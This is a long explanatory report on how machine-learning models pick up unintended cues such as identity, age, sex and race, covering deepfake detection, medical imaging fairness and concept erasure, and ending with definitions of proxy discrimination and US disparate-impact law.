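If the score is 0.9, the baseline is 0 and the separate effects add up to 0.3, the combined effect is the remaining 0.6. Dong and colleagues used the combined effect to measure identity, because people recognise a face from its features together rather than from one small patch. With only this part of the score, five detectors had AUCs of 82% to 99.6% on the FaceForensics++ dataset and 44% to 49% on Celeb-DF.

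Dong and colleagues conclude that identity misleads detectors on new data. Guessing would also give 50%, so a safer conclusion is that this part of the score stops being useful there. The combined effect is also only a proxy for identity, because it includes anything else that depends on several parts of the face, such as mismatched lighting.

The detectors' overall performance also fell sharply on new collections. One had an AUC of 99.88% on FaceForensics++, 64.05% on Celeb-DF and 48.73% on DFDC-V2, a particularly difficult collection. The new collections also contain fakes made with other methods, so identity doesn't account for the whole drop. When the team added training fakes that closely matched the identity of the real faces, the AUC on Celeb-DF rose to 76.35%. This supports the identity explanation, but the added fakes also gave the detector more varied traces of manipulation to learn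 from.

*FairTalking-Bench* (2026), a collection of talking-head videos for testing fake-video detectors, includes a test in which the real and fake videos show the same people. Detectors did worse on this test, where knowing who is in a video gives no clue to whether it is fake.

Identity can be a legitimate cue for a deepfake detector. *SELFI* (2025) explains that some methods deliberately look for a mismatch between the identity a face appears to have and the identity that remains hidden in the image. That mismatch is a sign of manipulation that can occur with anyone's face, whereas memorising which people appeared in the fake videos doesn't help a detector judge someone new.

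### The same patient in training and testing

Medical datasets often contain several images of each patient. MIMIC-CXR, one of the chest X-ray collections used to study race, has 377,110 images of 65,379 patients, an average of almost six each. If developers randomly assign individual images from such a collection to the training and test sets, most patients with several images will appear in both.

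Suppose a collection has ten scans of each of 100 patients, half of whom have a disease, and developers randomly assign 80% of the scans to the training set. Practically every patient in the test set will also appear in the training set. A model that matched each test scan to the same patient's training scans and repeated their diagnosis could get nearly every test scan right without detecting any sign of the disease. It would be right half the time on new patients. This is data leakage as Kapoor and Narayanan use the term, because the test no longer resembles the model's real task.

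Real models are unlikely to rely on identity alone, so the inflation will usually be smaller than in this example. Researchers usually guard against it by keeping all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set. Raumanns and colleagues went further and excluded repeat images of the same patient, which reduced their main collection from 69,982 lesions to 35,884. About half of the original images could therefore have leaked information between training and testing.

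Dividing the data by patient also matters when predicting race. A patient's recorded race is normally the same for every scan, so a network could predict it by recognizing the patient. Gichoya and colleagues divided their data this way and tested their networks at other hospitals, so recognition of individual patients cannot explain their results.

### Faces, grooming and photography

The most disputed claims about unintended cues concern traits that people may want to keep private. In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a model shown dating-site photographs of one gay and one heterosexual man could tell which was which 81% of the time. They argued that the model used grooming as well as fixed facial features, possibly shaped by hormones before birth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied that make-up, glasses, facial hair and camera angle could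 explain the result. A photograph taken from slightly below makes the jaw look larger, so a habit of holding the camera low can look like a difference in facial structure.

High accuracy cannot settle this dispute, because people choose their own dating photographs and anything in them may vary with the trait. The COCO experiments show that pose, framing and colour can carry a lot of information even when the face is hidden. Cropping a photograph to the face removes the scene but leaves the angle, lighting, expression and grooming.

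The same argument arose over politics. In 2021, Kosinski reported that a model could tell liberals from conservatives in about 72% of pairs of profile photographs. Part of that accuracy came from age, sex and ethnicity, which are visible in a face and related to political views. Kosinski and two colleagues later photographed 591 people in a laboratory, with neutral expressions, the same pose, and no make-up or jewellery. After they removed the influence of age, sex and ethnicity, the correlation between predicted and actual political orientation was 0.22. The face therefore seems to carry some information even when grooming, pose and photography are controlled, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in political orientation. That information need not be inborn, since diet, health and habits also change how a face looks.

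## Does a model that encodes an attribute also use it?

A model whose features contain information about a patient's race, age or sex does not necessarily use that information to make a diagnosis. If it does, this may be justified, because some diseases are more common at certain ages or in one sex. Researchers therefore need to find out whether a model's predictions depend on the attribute and, if so, why. Recent tests on medical images suggest that predictions often depend on age and sex, mainly because these attributes help predict the diagnosis in the training data.

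### What a probe shows

The usual test for encoded information is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict the attribute from a frozen network's features (the numbers it computes for each image). Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, showed that a probe can succeed even when the network did not learn about the attribute in training. On chest X-rays from Stanford, a probe identified race with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 from the features of a network trained to detect disease. It did almost as well (0.77 to 0.79) with a network trained only on everyday photographs, which cannot have learned anything about race in X-rays. With a network that had random weights, the AUCs were 0.67 to 0.75.

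A probe learns its own weights for the features, which may differ from the disease classifier's. Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers and uses the first as its disease score. If the second number differs between racial groups, a probe can predict race from it, but changing that number would not affect the disease score.

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) trained chest X-ray models to encode more or less information about age and measured whether their fairness changed. They trained some models on data in which patients with fluid around the lungs were about 11 years older than the others, and other models on data with balanced ages. Among models from which a probe could guess age equally well, to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of patients' age after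 training on the unbalanced data, but by only 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

A model can also encode an attribute and be unfair without the encoding causing the unfairness. Brown and colleagues studied a skin model that encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Changing how strongly it encoded age did not consistently change the gap.

### When a model should depend on age or sex

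Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so an accurate model has to give women positive results more often. Its predictions then carry information about sex, and so must the features behind them, as Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*

Removing all of this information forces the model to make mistakes. If the features reveal nothing about group membership, the model must give positive results at the same rate in both groups. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, state the consequence, where π is the share of a group that has the disease:

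error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of the other are ill. A model that labels 20% of each group ill must miss at least 10 ill people in every 100 in the first group and flag at least 10 healthy people in every 100 in the second, however clear the images are.

Brown and colleagues therefore use the term *shortcut* only for dependence on an attribute that makes a model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. Such dependence is easiest to recognise when the attribute is associated with the outcome only in the training data. Achara and colleagues trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans in which the disease was much more common in one sex, then tested them on scans with the pattern reversed. These networks did markedly worse than networks whose training and test data had the same balance. The drop was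 smaller when the team varied race instead of sex, but they had too few scans of Black people to create an equally strong imbalance.

### Erasing an attribute

*Concept erasure* goes further than a probe. Researchers remove an attribute from the features, retrain the disease classifier on what remains, and measure how much accuracy it loses. Ritvij Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, used it to study age and sex. (This is not Nirek Sharma, who devised the test for proxy features described earlier.)

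Sharma first found the "age direction" by subtracting the average features of patients under 60 from those of patients aged 60 or over, and found the sex direction in the same way. After making the two directions perpendicular and scaling each to a length of 1, Sharma put them in the rows of a matrix D and calculated

x̃ = Px, where P = I − DᵀD

Here x is a patient's original list of features, x̃ is the new one, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The formula subtracts the part of x that lies along the age and sex directions.

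Suppose we want to erase only age from data with two features, whose averages are (5, 3) for older patients and (2, −1) for younger ones. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to a length of 1. The older patients' average extends 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4 in this direction, and subtracting 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.76, −1.32). The same calculation for the younger patients also gives (1.76, −1.32), so the averages no longer differ.

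Sharma tested six *foundation models*, which are large networks trained on many images so that other developers can reuse their features. Sharma used two datasets of retinal photographs to detect glaucoma, and one dataset of chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Testing three models on each of these four tasks gave 12 settings. Erasing age and sex lowered the AUC in all 12, by between 0.008 and 0.090. The AUC fell less when Sharma erased directions calculated after randomly reassigning age and sex among the patients.

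The amount of information a model encoded did not predict how much its performance fell when that information was erased. In PAPILA, the smaller retinal dataset, the general-purpose model DINOv2 encoded less about age than RETFound, a model trained on 1.6 million retinal images. Yet erasure lowered DINOv2's performance by 0.090 and RETFound's by only 0.057.

### Shortcut or shared biology

A loss in performance after erasing age has two possible explanations. The classifier may give older-looking eyes higher glaucoma scores because glaucoma is more common among the older people in the data, which Sharma calls a *shortcut*. Or glaucoma and ageing may change the eye in similar ways, so that erasing age also erases signs of the disease, which Sharma calls *overlap*. Both glaucoma and ageing affect the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

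Matching can separate the two explanations. Sharma paired each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of the same age, retrained the classifier on these pairs alone, and erased age and sex again. Within the pairs, age and sex barely predict who is ill, so a classifier cannot gain from using them as a shortcut, and erasing them should not hurt its performance. Overlap comes from the images themselves, so if it is the explanation, erasure should still hurt performance. Sharma repeated this with 20 random pairings and subtracted the average performance loss from erasing randomly reassigned ages and sexes.

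The table gives the largest AUC loss among the three models for each task. The last two columns show the loss beyond that of random erasure.

| Task and dataset | All patients | Matched on age | Matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.022 | 0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.090 | none | not tested |
| Enlarged heart, chest X-rays | 0.026 | 0.008 | under 0.001 |
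| Fluid around the lungs, chest X-rays | 0.022 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

Sharma concludes that shortcuts are the best explanation for all 12 losses. Matching on age alone would have suggested overlap in four settings, but the losses in those settings disappeared once Sharma also matched on sex. An auditor who uses this test should therefore match patients on every attribute the erasure removes.

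The evidence from PAPILA is the weakest. The dataset yielded only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well, and its healthy patients are younger than its ill ones because of how its creators assembled it.

Sharma also uses "shortcut" more broadly than Brown and colleagues do. Matching removes any link between age and disease, whether the link is an accident of data collection or true of patients in general. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, so it may be appropriate for a classifier to use age. The test therefore suggests that the classifiers used age and sex as predictors, but not that this was a mistake.

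Erasing age and sex from the ODIR-5K features lowered the AUC for cataract by about 0.01, and the loss disappeared after matching. Sharma describes cataract as an age-related disease without a shortcut, because the models still had AUCs of about 0.96 on the matched eyes. But Sharma treats the same pattern of losses for glaucoma as evidence of a shortcut.

### Checking the test against known answers

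Sharma also built cases in which the right answer was known. In one, Sharma replaced some healthy people in ODIR-5K with younger ones, which made age a better predictor of glaucoma without changing the disease. RETFound's loss among all patients nearly doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058, but the extra loss after matching on age hardly changed (0.006 to 0.005), so the added association did not distort the test's result.

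Sharma also created an overlap by shifting ill patients' features half a standard deviation in the age direction. The test detected it, with an extra loss of 0.024 on chest X-rays and 0.007 on ODIR-5K. When Sharma instead created a pure age shortcut, the test wrongly detected overlap in three of six attempts with DINOv2's features but never with RETFound's. These false losses reached 0.005, so Sharma considers losses below that too small to interpret.

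These checks also show that the test can miss shared biology. The overlap that Sharma created in ODIR-5K raised the loss among all patients to 0.125, but the matched test measured only 0.007 because the classifier rebuilt much of the erased signal from related features. The test detected no overlap even when Sharma defined the disease by how far a patient's features extended in the age direction. The results support shortcuts as the main cause of the measured losses, but the test could have missed some real overlap.

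### What linear erasure leaves behind

The projection gives the groups the same average feature values, which stops a linear classifier (one that adds up weighted features) from predicting the attribute, but other differences between the groups can remain. Suppose a feature is always −2 or 2 in older patients and −1 or 1 in younger ones, with each value equally common. Both averages are zero, and ranking patients by the feature gives an AUC of 0.5, but a model that uses the feature's absolute value can separate the groups perfectly.

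After Sharma's erasure, linear probes could no longer predict age from the features. A small neural network still identified people aged 60 or over from RETFound's ODIR-5K features with an AUC of 0.715, down from 0.722 before erasure. LEACE, a method designed to stop every linear classifier from recovering an attribute, left the AUC at 0.721. An auditor who checks erasure with only a linear probe could wrongly conclude that the age information is gone.

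Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found the same weakness in chest X-ray models. After they applied LEACE, a nonlinear probe still identified sex with an AUC of 0.994. But the erasure changed the diagnoses. Before erasure, classifiers using one model's features wrongly called ill patients healthy 16.7 percentage points more often among those under 40 than among those in the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap to 5.4 points and lowered the classifiers' AUC by about 0.02. With another model's features, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. These figures come from three training runs, but they are further evidence that the classifiers had been using age.

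Dependence on age can also grow without affecting overall accuracy. When Sharma trained part of RETFound further on PAPILA, the AUC barely changed, but the correlation between age and the glaucoma score among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. An auditor can calculate this correlation with only the scores, ages and diagnoses, although it does not reveal why the scores follow age.

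### Equal rankings, unequal false alarms

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared results between groups instead of examining features. They tested 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of nine sets of frozen features and 13 findings, on patients from two American hospitals that record race. Within each hospital, no model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, differed by race to a statistically significant degree.

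The results were different when each model applied a single decision threshold, the score above which it reports a finding, to everyone. The rate of false alarms differed significantly between racial groups in 107 of the 117 models at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. In the median model, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding in Boston and 6 at Stanford. Chance alone would produce gaps of about 4 and 3.

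Both results can hold if all the scores in one group are higher by the same amount. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and ill patients score 2 points higher on average than healthy patients of the same group. The AUC is then 0.92 in every group. If healthy patients average 0 in one group and 0.5 in another, a threshold of 1.2 gives:

| Group | Healthy patients wrongly flagged | Ill patients correctly flagged |
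|---|---|---|
| Healthy average of 0 | 12% | 79% |
| Healthy average of 0.5 | 24% | 90% |

The models can therefore raise fewer false alarms for one group of patients while missing more of that group's illness. Among Boston patients under 40, they typically raised false alarms on 13% of X-rays from Hispanic or Latino patients and detected 50% of the findings. For White patients, the figures were 28% and 70%.

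A shortcut can cause this kind of shift. If a classifier adds the same amount to every older patient's score, the order of patients within each age group stays the same, and so does the group's AUC. But if older patients are ill more often, the AUC for everyone together rises, and erasure removes that gain. Sharma measured losses in this combined ranking, and such losses are compatible with equal rankings within groups. Sharma had no data on race for the retinal images and did not study it in the X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test what caused the shifts. For age, they also found significant differences in ranking in 64 of the 117 models.

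Differences between patients can also shift the scores. Glocker and colleagues resampled their test X-rays so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. The groups' error rates were then almost equal for the label "no finding", but still differed for fluid around the lungs.

The study by Lotfinia and colleagues gives auditors a reason to compare error rates at the threshold a hospital will use, and to examine that threshold before asking for a new model. Comparing AUCs alone would have missed the problem. Sharma's test helps with the separate question of why a prediction depends on an attribute, but it requires access to the model's features.

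Lotfinia and colleagues also identify several errors that can produce false findings. When they pooled patients from different hospitals, the AUC appeared to differ by race in 40 models, because the racial groups came from the hospitals in different proportions. Another error was treating several X-rays of one patient as independent. When the team randomly reassigned race among patients, 52% of tests that made this error showed a statistically significant difference in false alarms, compared with 5% of tests that accounted for repeated images.

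The study found no significant difference in AUC, but it could have missed real differences in ranking. In Boston, the median gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUC was 0.060, and a gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant, even before the correction for testing many models.

### Does fairness carry over to a new hospital?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections. In the Boston data, models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and the label "no finding". Training methods that discourage shortcuts narrowed the gaps with little loss of AUC.

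But fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between the two for 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute. It was negative in five and only weakly positive in three more.

Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and attribute, models that encoded little demographic information had smaller gaps on average than the models that had been fairest in Boston. The most successful training method was an adversarial one that removed information about the attribute from the network's features. This suggests that models which rely less on demographic shortcuts stay fairer in new hospitals, but the evidence is indirect because the amount of encoded information is only a proxy for reliance. The paper's p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, also overstate the certainty, since the 42 settings share datasets and models and so can't provide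 that much independent evidence.

Parikh and colleagues found that removing too much information can make a model less fair. In the Dutch dataset, a standard set of personal records, they made the outcome much rarer in one group and then removed nearly all information about group membership from the features. The gap in error rates rose from 5 to 31 percentage points, and the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. When they instead removed only the group differences that remained among people with the same outcome, the gap was 3 points and the AUC was 0.89.

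On chest X-rays, both approaches reduced the gap in error rates, but a probe could still identify sex with an AUC of about 0.6. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier successes with such methods also came from removing only part of the information. That would reconcile their results with those of Yang and colleagues, since a model can encode more about a group than accurate predictions require.

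Whether fairness transfers also depends on how the hospitals differ. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that equal error rates carry over when the only change is how common a disease is in each group. If a group's ill patients produce the same mix of images at both hospitals, and its healthy patients do too, a model with fixed parameters and a fixed threshold will have the same error rates for that group at both. Equal rates of positive results are not guaranteed to carry over.

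Real hospitals can differ in other ways, such as their equipment and how ill their patients are. One model that Yang and colleagues trained on Stanford X-rays misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate at Stanford. In Boston, it made this mistake about 3 percentage points more often for women. The researchers chose a new threshold for each dataset, which may explain part of the change. They recommend that hospitals keep monitoring a model's results for each group while it is in use.

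## When does using a proxy count as discrimination?

A lender that scores people by the length of their credit history favours older applicants, even if it never looks at a date of birth, because nobody aged 22 can have held a credit card for 15 years. Whether this is age discrimination depends on what makes a feature an objectionable proxy, which scholars and courts disagree about. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compared the existing definitions and found that they differ in whether they rely on statistical association, causation or intention. He concluded that the term covers a cluster of related concerns and has no single correct definition.

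### Why correlation condemns too much

The simplest definition of a proxy is any feature that correlates with a protected attribute. An auditor can apply it with data alone, without seeing the model or guessing at anyone's motives, and it covers every feature a model might use to infer that attribute. Under this definition, the length of a credit history is a proxy for age, but so are income, home ownership and years in a job. Almost any two interesting facts about people are correlated to some degree, so a lender that dropped every such proxy would have little data left to use.

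Requiring a strong correlation does not solve the problem. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the variant that causes sickle-cell anaemia. The result is associated with race, but it would be odd to say that a doctor who uses it to predict the disease is discriminating by race. One proposed refinement counts a feature as a proxy only if the protected attribute predicts the outcome better than the feature does. Under this definition, the genetic test is not a proxy, and neither is credit history if it predicts default better than age does.

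The strength of a correlation also depends on whom the auditor includes. The length of a person's credit history is a good clue to age among people who grew up in the United States, but it would be a poor one among recent immigrants, because a newcomer of 50 may have no American credit history. The proxy-capacity test described earlier measures the association more carefully, but like a correlation, it doesn't measure how the model uses the feature.

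### Association plus influence

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, set two conditions. Some calculation inside the model must be strongly associated with the protected attribute, and its result must influence the model's output. Their software treats the model as a program, cuts out each part in turn, and measures both. If X is the result of the part and Z is the protected attribute, the association is

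association = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The association is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each completely determines the other. The influence is how often the model's decision changes when the part's result for one random person is replaced by its result for another.

In an invented example, a model approves applicants who have at least eight years of credit history and no missed payments. Half of the applicants are under 30. Of the younger half, 90% have less than eight years of credit history, compared with 10% of the older half. The association between the eight-year test and being under 30 is then 0.36. Replacing an applicant's test result with a random applicant's changes the result half the time, but it can change the decision only for applicants with no missed payments. If 80% of applicants have no missed payments, regardless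 of the length of their credit history, the test's influence on the decision is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. Whether the test counts as a proxy for youth depends on the auditor's thresholds for association and influence.

A proxy and the protected attribute must each predict the other. A complete credit file may reveal someone's age, but age does not reveal the contents of the file, so the file as a whole is not a proxy. The eight-year test extracted from it may be one. Datta and colleagues chose this rule because a model's inputs, if there are enough of them, can nearly always predict a protected attribute when combined, so a one-way rule would prohibit most machine learning.

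Looking inside the model helps when someone has hidden the discrimination. Suppose half the applicants in every ZIP code are keen to borrow. A bank accepts only the keen applicants from mostly White ZIP codes and only the reluctant ones from mostly Black ZIP codes. Both groups get offers at the same rate, so an auditor who compares the rates finds nothing wrong. Inspecting the model would reveal the step that sorts people by ZIP code. Datta and colleagues use a similar example, and prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once.

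They also tested the method on the Adult income data, treating a high predicted income as an approved loan. They left out gender, but the first question in the resulting decision tree was about relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The repair software kept this question but greatly reduced its influence by replacing a later question about education with a constant.

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper, acknowledges that the method can miss cases in which many weak cues add up. The method also needs data on the protected attribute, which many companies do not collect.

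A feature can meet both conditions without any apparent discrimination. Tschantz imagines software that predicts which exit gym members will want to be picked up from, based on the locker room they used. Men and women use separate locker rooms, so the locker room is an almost perfect proxy for sex and influences the prediction, but it is useful because of its location in the building. Datta and colleagues deal with such cases by having a person judge whether each flagged use is acceptable. Their method can show that a loan model relies on a close proxy for age, but the lender or a court still has to decide whether that is wrong.

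### Causal paths from the attribute

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) starts from a diagram of what causes what. In the credit example, one arrow runs from age to length of credit history, and another runs from length of credit history to the score. The paper describes two ways to judge such a path.

A sceptic objects to every path from the protected attribute to the decision unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, one that the attribute influences in a way we accept. The standard example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, their rate was slightly higher. Anyone who accepts department choice as a resolving variable will find no discrimination on that path. The benevolent view accepts every path unless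 it passes through a variable we have labelled a proxy.

The method shows where people disagree, but it can't settle who is right. Two people can use the same diagram and still classify credit history differently. One may call it a resolving variable because they think years of repaying debts are fair evidence of reliability, while the other may consider it a proxy for age.

Once somebody has labelled a feature as a proxy, Kilbertus and colleagues have an exact test. Changing the proxy, and letting everything that depends on it change too, must leave the distribution of scores the same:

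P(score | do(proxy = p)) = P(score | do(proxy = p′)) for all p and p′

Here "do" means setting the proxy to a value by intervention, as in an experiment, instead of observing people who already have that value. Suppose each extra year of history leads people to open 0.2 more accounts, and the model gives 10 points per account. An extra year then indirectly raises the score by 2 points. To pass the test, the model must subtract 2 points for each year of history. Deleting the length of history from the inputs would leave the indirect effect in place.

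Older people may still score higher after this correction if age affects the number of accounts in other ways, and the definition allows that. The corrected model could also fail the test used by Datta and colleagues, because history length still changes the score when the number of accounts is held fixed. Tschantz shows that the opposite disagreement can also occur. If a model ignores a proxy but uses an exact copy of it, the proxy does not directly influence the model, but changing the proxy still changes the output.

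The main practical difficulty is supplying the diagram. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that it is generally impossible to tell from data alone whether a model has unresolved discrimination, because different causes can produce identical data. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) likewise notes that both tests are only as reliable as the diagram. The definition also leaves out proxies that the protected attribute does not cause. In Tschantz's example, an employer wants to avoid workers with high medical costs, so it prefers applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health explains both the willingness and the low costs, and neither causes the other.

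### Why the feature is useful

The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz ask why a feature helps predict the outcome. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) presents their best example. US law prohibits some insurers from using genetic information, but an insurer's algorithm instead uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because members tend to have the genes for the disease. If the insurer already knew who had those genes, membership would not improve its predictions.

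For credit history, the corresponding test compares people of the same age. If those with longer histories still default less often, credit history carries information beyond age. An auditor can also train the model with and without age to see whether including age lowers the weight on credit history. But Tschantz warns that some methods divide the weight between equally useful features. A feature's weight may then fall from 1 to 0.5 when a second feature is added, and each will look like a proxy for the other.

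In Hellman's counterexample, a lender's algorithm has no data on race but learns to use ZIP codes, and so rejects Black and Latino applicants disproportionately. ZIP codes also reflect wealth and income, so they would help predict repayment even among people of the same race. On Hellman's reading, Prince and Schwarcz would not call the ZIP code a proxy, because its usefulness does not come *only* from race. Yet the definition that Tschantz quotes from them requires only that the usefulness come "at least in part" from the unequal effect. That wording could include the ZIP code and perhaps credit history, so an auditor's conclusion could depend on which version they adopt.

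### Intention and history

In US constitutional law, a neutral rule counts as discrimination by proxy only if somebody chose it for its effect on the protected group. The leading case is *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), about a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for state jobs. Almost 98% of veterans were men. The Supreme Court held that the law did not discriminate by sex unless legislators had adopted it because of its effect on women, not merely despite it.

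The intention test works well when a lender demands a long credit history to keep out young people. It misses nearly every other case in this report, because developers rarely tell a model to look for proxies. The Facebook group, the ZIP code, and the hospital risk score that underestimated Black patients' needs would all be acceptable under this test.

The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson distinguishes the practical problem of keeping proxies out of a model from the *hard proxy problem* of deciding which connections make something a proxy. According to Hellman, Johnson's answer is that a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the group. The feature need not correlate with the group today. This account explains what is troubling about ZIP codes, which reflect past segregation, but not what is troubling about the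 Facebook group, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other's support even in a society that had always treated them fairly.

On this account, a 22-year-old's short credit history is not a proxy for age, because it results from having had little time to borrow rather than from discrimination. A widow's short history might be a proxy for sex if lenders had once refused her credit, or had recorded the couple's accounts only under her husband's name.

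### Hellman's answer

Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that these accounts all describe real uses of the word "proxy", and that the word itself gives no basis for choosing between them. People want to know when to treat the use of a feature *as if* it were the use of the protected attribute. Calling a feature a proxy in this sense means that the decision-maker must justify using it to the same standard as using the attribute itself, not that using it is wrong.

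A further question is whether discriminating "because of" an attribute refers to the decision-maker's reasons or to the causes of the decision. Suppose a manager sincerely rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously rates a Black applicant lower. Race caused the decision, but it was not the manager's reason. Machine-learning models have no reasons of their own, so they can discriminate by proxy if causes count, but almost never if only reasons do.

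The other question is why the law protects some attributes and not others. Hellman's view is that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. A feature should therefore count as a proxy if the attribute is among the causes of the decision and using the feature expresses something similar to using the attribute itself. Rejecting graduates of a women's college expresses much the same as rejecting women, so the college is a proxy for sex. ZIP codes in lending are less clear, but they plausibly count as a proxy for race because many people know their history. A university that favours applicants whose parents did not attend college is not using a proxy for race in this sense, even though it does so to admit more Black and Latino students.

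By this standard, credit history is probably not a proxy for age, because rejecting someone for a short history does not obviously demean the young. But the emphasis on expression creates a problem in machine learning, where a combination of fifty browsing habits can reveal a person's race better than a ZIP code can, yet has no social meaning that anyone would recognise. Under Hellman's account, using the best-hidden proxies does not seem to count as proxy discrimination, unless their effects can themselves express contempt.

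### Treatment and impact in US law

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from *disparate impact*, using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification. Using a proxy can be either. An employer that rejects graduates of women's colleges to avoid hiring women commits disparate treatment. If its software learns to reject these graduates without anyone intending it, the usual claim is disparate impact, and the employer can defend the practice by showing a business need for it.

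Employers may find that defence easy to establish for a model trained to predict job performance. Tschantz cites several legal scholars who expect most such models to pass, because their inputs correlate with performance by design. Two others, James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, propose a stricter rule that would require employers to show that a model's scores explain performance rather than merely correlate with it.

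Whether someone can bring a disparate impact claim depends on the statute. The table draws mainly on *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that regulates consumer lending.

| Area | Can unequal effects be unlawful without intent? |
|---|---|
| Employment | Yes (*Griggs v. Duke Power*, 1971) |
| Age discrimination in employment | Yes (*Smith v. City of Jackson*, 2005) |
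| Housing, including mortgages | Yes (*Inclusive Communities*, 2015) |
| Other credit | The Supreme Court has not decided; the CFPB says no |
| The Constitution's equal protection clause | No (*Feeney*, 1979) |

### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Federal Trade Commission has since stopped bringing such claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and reversed a position that federal regulators had held since 1977.

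The dispute over the rule is about how to read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB points out that the Act does not mention disparate impact and lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. Opponents of the rule can point to the Senate report on the 1976 version, which said that courts were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a lawsuit in Washington, D.C. seeks to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October 2026. The center, which represents them, announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

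The regulation now uses the intention test. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they stand in for a protected characteristic and the lender chose or used them to favour or harm people who have it. Hellman quotes a nearly identical test from a July 2025 memorandum by the attorney general to recipients of federal funds, including universities. A university that favours first-generation students to increase diversity could therefore fail the same test that a lender passes when its algorithm learns to use ZIP codes. Whether the Constitution forbids the university's preference is still in dispute.

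The regulation lets a lender with a statistically sound scoring system use age itself, provided that applicants aged 62 or over receive at least as many points as the most favoured younger group. There is no such exception for race or sex. Because the lender can openly give a 22-year-old fewer points for being 22, young applicants would gain little if the law treated credit history as a proxy for age. The regulation also lets married or formerly married applicants correct a misleading credit history by adding information. On request, a lender that considers credit history must take account of a spouse's or former spouse's accounts if the applicant can show that they accurately reflect the applicant's own creditworthiness.

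### What remains open to challenge

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that the federal retreat does not change the Fair Housing Act or state law. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims, so the new rule matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. The article names New Jersey as the most notable state that recognises such claims. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. This is the simple association test, but correlation alone does not make an employer liable.

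Private plaintiffs can still sue under the employment statutes. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal court in California dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers using its software. In May 2025, it allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. If the law defined discrimination only as intentional, the 2024 ruling would have ended the case.

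### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

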